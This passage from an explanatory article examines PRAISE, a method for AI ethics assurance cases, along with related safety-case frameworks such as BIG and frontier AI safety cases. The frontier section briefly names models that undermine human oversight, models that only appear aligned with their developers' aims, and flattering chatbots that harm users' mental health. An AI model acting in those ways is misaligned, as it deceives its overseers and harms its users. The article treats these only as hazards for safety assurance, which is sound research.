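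Kaas and colleagues say PRAISE helped identify an issue that people might otherwise have overlooked, the autonomy of clinicians. This is plausible, because the existing assurance work had focused more on patients, providers and the developer. But nobody examined Dora with a different method for comparison. Habli and Porter had also co-written an article on accountability and safety in healthcare AI in 2020, so they may have brought the concern with them. Interviews with junior doctors might have uncovered it too. A fairer test would be to give two similar teams the same information about a system, have only one of them use PRAISE, and compare the problems they found.

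The study led to proposals for change. A hospital could quickly introduce a telephone number for worried patients, while "advocate for legislation" is much vaguer. Porter and colleagues' test also requires the changes to improve equity, but Kaas and colleagues report no change that a hospital had made and measured.

There is no evidence yet on whether people respond better to systems that have an ethics case. The patients' high ratings can't settle this, because the team used them as evidence in building the case. Dora's later growth can't either, because 12 trusts had commissioned it before the study came out. Researchers would have to compare similar systems with and without ethics cases, and so far only one system has one.

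### Other systems

No results from the wider Dora workshops appear to have been published by December 2026, and no independent team appears to have published an ethics assurance case based on PRAISE or an evaluation of the method. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy gives Dora as its only example of PRAISE in use. York researchers have since built PRAISE into their BIG argument, which is a broader template for AI safety cases rather than a trial of PRAISE.

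One project that might have used PRAISE is ATRACT, in which several British universities are developing a drone to help army medics find wounded soldiers and decide whom to treat first. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* (Lee, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) addresses much the same problem of turning principles into engineering practice, and it appeared in the same journal as Porter and colleagues' paper, but it neither uses nor cites PRAISE.

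Lee, Kenning and colleagues wrote their own checklist instead of using PRAISE. The checklist, set out in *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, starts from the Ministry of Defence's five principles (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability) and adds beneficence, justice and non-maleficence. Developers fill in a short form that records whether they have dealt with each heading, and a long one that explains how. The checklist overlaps with PRAISE because both draw on medical ethics. Unlike PRAISE, it covers responsibility and has developers map who is responsible at each stage, but it has no equivalent of the justice module. Lee and colleagues had not yet begun testing the drone, so the checklist is unproven as well.

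Others have developed their own methods of ethics assurance. The York programme that helped to fund PRAISE also worked with the Alan Turing Institute and a government unit on Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, an open-source platform on which project teams and stakeholders build assurance cases for digital healthcare together (University of York, *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems*, 2024). *E-LENS* (2025) proposes ethics assurance cases that start from users' requirements and could support certification. *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026) uses simulation and optimisation to explore moral tensions in a swarm of drones that scares birds away from airport runways.

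## How does an ethics case relate to a safety case?

In PRAISE, safety is part of ethics. Avoiding harm is an ethical concern, so every safety concern is an ethical one, but ethics requires more than avoiding harm. Engineers often treat ethics instead as something to add once a system is safe. Porter and colleagues find this understandable, since safety engineering already has established methods.

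A company with a good safety case can therefore reuse it. The robo-taxi operator could cite its safety case in the harm module to support the claim that it has managed the danger of collisions. It would still have to argue separately about the other harms in that module, such as lost privacy. It might also need to rework some of its evidence. For example, the justice module would need evidence of how the remaining risk falls on passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, which an overall collision rate doesn't show.

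### What carries over from safety engineering

A safety argument depends on risk management, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a repeated process. Engineers define the system and its setting, then look for hazards, the potential sources of harm. They eliminate a hazard if they can. Otherwise they make the harm less likely or less severe, record the remaining risk, and monitor it until the system goes out of service. A hazard log helps them track their remaining work.

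An ethics team can work in much the same way. For example, the robo-taxis film pedestrians, which puts their privacy at risk. The operator can't eliminate this hazard if the taxis need cameras to drive, but it could blur faces and delete recordings after a day. The team would log the remaining risk (someone might still recognise a neighbour by her coat) and later check that the operator was deleting the recordings. Because the team has written down the claim and its evidence, a resident could dispute the claim.

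Numerical requirements are harder to set in an ethics case than in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists safety requirements for a satellite system that detects wildfires. The system must place a fire within 200 metres of its true location, inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting, and identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures. It must also raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Engineers can test the system against each of these figures, but there is no agreed unit for measuring undue nudging, and so no agreed limit on it.

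Safety engineers also rely on judgement, but they have conventions for it. In the UK they reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever owns the risk may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The car industry has an international standard, ISO 26262, which defines levels of safety integrity.

PRAISE has no comparable stopping rule, and the British rule wouldn't be enough. That rule compares the effort of reducing a risk with the improvement gained, regardless of whether the people exposed to the risk get anything in return. It also lets the risk owner decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Under PRAISE, the operator can't simply accept a risk on the taxi drivers' behalf, because they might reasonably reject it. Ethics cases also lack the regulatory backing that safety cases have.

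### Two robo-taxi examples

Suppose the robo-taxis crash far less often than human drivers. The operator has dealt with every hazard on its list, independent engineers have checked the argument, and the regulator accepts the safety case. The taxis then put 300 local drivers out of work, and nobody offers them anything. The drivers bear a risk and get no benefit, which PRAISE rules out. The ethics case therefore fails even if the safety case contains no mistakes, and making the taxis safer wouldn't help.

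Fixing an unfairness can also undermine a safety case. Suppose the service covers the city centre but not a poorer district, where ordinary taxis then become scarce. The team notices this in the justice module and proposes extending the service there. But the engineers had argued only that the taxis were safe in the original area, with its wide streets and marked crossings. In the new district, cars park on both sides of narrow roads and children run out between them, so the old test results don't show how reliably a taxi would stop.

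The engineers would have to reopen the safety case, redefine the area, look for new hazards, retest the taxis, and perhaps limit them to 10 miles an hour there. Slower journeys would make the service less convenient, so the team would have to correct the benefits matrix. If pedestrians in the district still faced a higher risk than those in the centre, the team would have to examine this new inequality. The operator could avoid this work by leaving the district out, but it would then be achieving safety by making the service less fair, which Habli and colleagues say needs justification. A company that finished its safety case before considering ethics could easily miss these connections.

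### Other ways to argue about ethics

PRAISE has a fixed structure, which stakeholders help to fill in. Christopher Burr and David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute give stakeholders a larger role by having the people directly affected decide how to break each principle down into smaller claims. Patients might decide that a fair telephone service must never ring night workers while they sleep, which an engineer's template would probably not include.

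With this freedom, two teams could produce arguments with little in common, and a regulator would have to learn the structure of each. Participants might also leave out a claim that the company would find awkward. PRAISE at least requires every team to address autonomy and justice, but stakeholders who think the template lacks something, such as responsibility, have to persuade the team to change it.

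The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform builds on work like Burr and Leslie's. A team could in principle use the platform to write a case that follows the PRAISE template, so the two need not be rivals.

Other patterns cover a single property, such as fairness or explainability. A fairness pattern for a hiring system could go into much more detail about wrongful rejections than PRAISE does. But the company has to collect data on applicants' ethnicity to compare error rates across ethnic groups, and somebody has to weigh the loss of privacy against the gain in fairness. An argument about fairness alone doesn't cover both sides of that trade-off, though it could still support an ethics case, much as a safety case can.

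### The BIG argument

In March 2025, Habli, McDermid and colleagues used PRAISE as the basis for the top layer of BIG, a larger structure for AI safety cases. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", meaning that teams should balance safety against other ethical values, integrate the technical evidence with the social setting, and ground the argument in established safety practice.

The ethics layer keeps the main structure of PRAISE, including the claims in the justice module, but changes how safety fits in. The original pattern deals with physical safety mainly in the harm module, whereas Habli and colleagues say safety runs through every module. If clinicians meant to supervise a diagnostic system are afraid to disagree with it, the limit on their autonomy also removes a protection against wrong diagnoses. Similarly, the justice argument includes deciding whether a risk is proportionate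 to the benefits. This seems right, and it means a team can't simply insert a finished safety case into the harm module and consider safety settled.

The example for this layer is a robot that helps people with limited movement to dress at home. It can also control the heating, curtains and lights, and the user can contact a support team that monitors the robot. Developers would turn concerns such as privacy, dignity and autonomy into specific rules with a method called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural), which includes a formal language and software tools for writing them. The rules may conflict. If an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, for instance, respecting the request could expose them to the neighbours.

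The method could help with the shortage of practical ways to turn principles into requirements, but it would supply only part of an ethics case. Habli and colleagues don't fill in the three PRAISE matrices for the robot, or ask whether paid carers who lost work to it could reasonably reject its use.

The system layer is based on SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). Its main claim is that the whole system remains sufficiently safe throughout its life, both within its planned operating conditions and outside them. To describe those conditions, engineers have to know how people work in practice. Habli and colleagues cite a study of drug infusions in intensive care, where nurses may have good reason in an emergency to give a drug before the doctor has written the prescription. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the official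 procedure but could endanger the patient.

The argument below this one covers any model trained for one purpose and is based on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Developers translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the data, training and tests. The BIG paper's example is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden changes in dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians in the same cases. The developers gave the model information about changes in dose, penalised large ones during training, and brought the model's figure down to 8%.

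That is much closer to the clinicians' rate, but still nearly three times as high. Whether it is low enough depends partly on whether someone checks each dose, which is a matter for the system layer. It also depends on whether that person has the time and confidence to refuse a bad recommendation, which involves the ethics layer.

The remaining argument is about general-purpose models, which developers build without a particular final system in mind. For each dangerous capability, a team argues either that the model can't cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. This argument is parallel to the AMLAS one, and a team can link the two when it adapts a general-purpose model to a narrow task. The newer version of Dora might need both arguments.

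Habli and colleagues illustrate the layers with different systems and don't take any one system through the whole structure. They say case studies are urgently needed. Putting ethics at the top could also cause problems for regulators. A technically flawless "safety case" could fail because the system treats taxi drivers unfairly, and a regulator with legal powers only over safety might be unable to act on the unfairness.

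### Frontier AI

People who work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also taken an interest in safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases could be useful for both companies' self-regulation and government regulation. Work in this area has mostly concerned dangerous capabilities, such as undermining human oversight or helping someone make a biological weapon. Habli and colleagues point out that it generally treats these capabilities apart from any specific setting.

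A team can't use PRAISE to write a single ethics case for every use of a general-purpose chatbot, because the top claim refers to an intended purpose and context. One person may use the chatbot for homework and another for advice about chest pain. Nobody could list all the affected stakeholders, let alone record what each group gains and risks. A company would probably need a separate ethics case for each important use. Some harms, such as those from the energy used for training, would appear in every case because they occur before anyone uses the model.

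Habli and colleagues still see a place for arguments about capabilities, since some behaviours are worrying in any setting. They want developers to establish with high confidence that a model doesn't behave in these ways, and then assess the safety risk as soon as someone decides how to use it. They add that even the danger of biological weapons depends on context, because a model can contribute to an attack only if someone wants to carry one out and has the resources to do so.

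Feakins and colleagues are more critical. People justify frontier safety cases by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries, but they argue that this only works if developers also adopt those industries' methods. Much of the frontier work asks developers to argue, once they have built a model, that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. In aerospace, engineers make a long series of decisions to reduce the chance of an accident, and successful test flights are only part of the argument. For a frontier model, the decisions made before testing might include training it differently so that it is less able to help with weapons.

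Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards inconsistent. An influential framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues covers catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage is that large, and who decides. The harm a flattering chatbot does to its users' mental health might never reach that threshold, but a team using PRAISE would have to consider it.

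The sample argument from Feakins and colleagues covers models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that only appear to be aligned with their developers' aims. For each danger, they base the argument on controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This fixes the problem with timing, but the top claim, that the system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact, is still much narrower than a claim of ethical acceptability and isn't tied to a particular use. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues had briefly discussed safety over a system's whole life, so the difference between the two groups is partly one of emphasis.

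Borrowing more of the engineering method may not be enough, however. Long (2026), a PhD student in York's safety assurance community, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that people who try to apply the method to highly capable AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. Long places these problems in "agent foundations", the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

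Safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system, usually around the parts the designer controls. If they draw it too narrowly, they overlook some of the designer's responsibilities, and if they draw it too widely, they have to address risks the designer can't control. They also specify the operating conditions and usually concentrate on intended use. This is manageable for a robo-taxi in a five-mile area. It is much harder for an AI agent that writes its own software, rents computers and gives instructions to other agents. For example, the engineers would have to decide whether those other agents are part of the system. A team using PRAISE would face the same question as soon as it tried to fill in the top claim.

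Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative safety methods to struggle with frontier models, but they think other techniques can transfer, including the basic process of finding hazards and reducing risk. Long doubts that anyone knows how to apply this process to highly capable AI, or whether it works there. This doubt matters less for narrow systems like the robo-taxis, whose developers can say fairly precisely what the system is and where it will be used.

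### Do safety cases work?

PRAISE may also inherit a more basic weakness from safety cases. Habli and colleagues report criticism that there is little robust evidence that safety cases are effective in regulation. Industries have adopted them mainly because they seem sensible. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in GSN, but that figure doesn't show how many accidents those safety cases prevented.

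The method has also failed in practice. The RAF lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, and the review that followed described how safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". The format may encourage it, because the top claim is the conclusion the company wants, and the writers can look for support for it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly thinks that safety cases for frontier AI harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

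Defenders reply that these are failures to use the method properly. Habli and colleagues argue that the method's greatest strength is the habit of thinking about safety openly and continually, and that a written report is of little use without that habit. Feakins and colleagues similarly answer Greenblatt that a proper safety case should consist largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

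This is plausible, but it makes the method hard to test. If people blame every failure on a badly written safety case, no accident can count as evidence against the method. To test it, researchers would have to judge the quality of safety cases before knowing how the systems performed, and compare similar projects with and without safety cases. Serious accidents are rare, so this could take many years.

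Ethics cases would be harder still to test. A crash can show that a safety case was wrong, but when a system treats patients or taxi drivers unfairly, there may be no comparable event to investigate.
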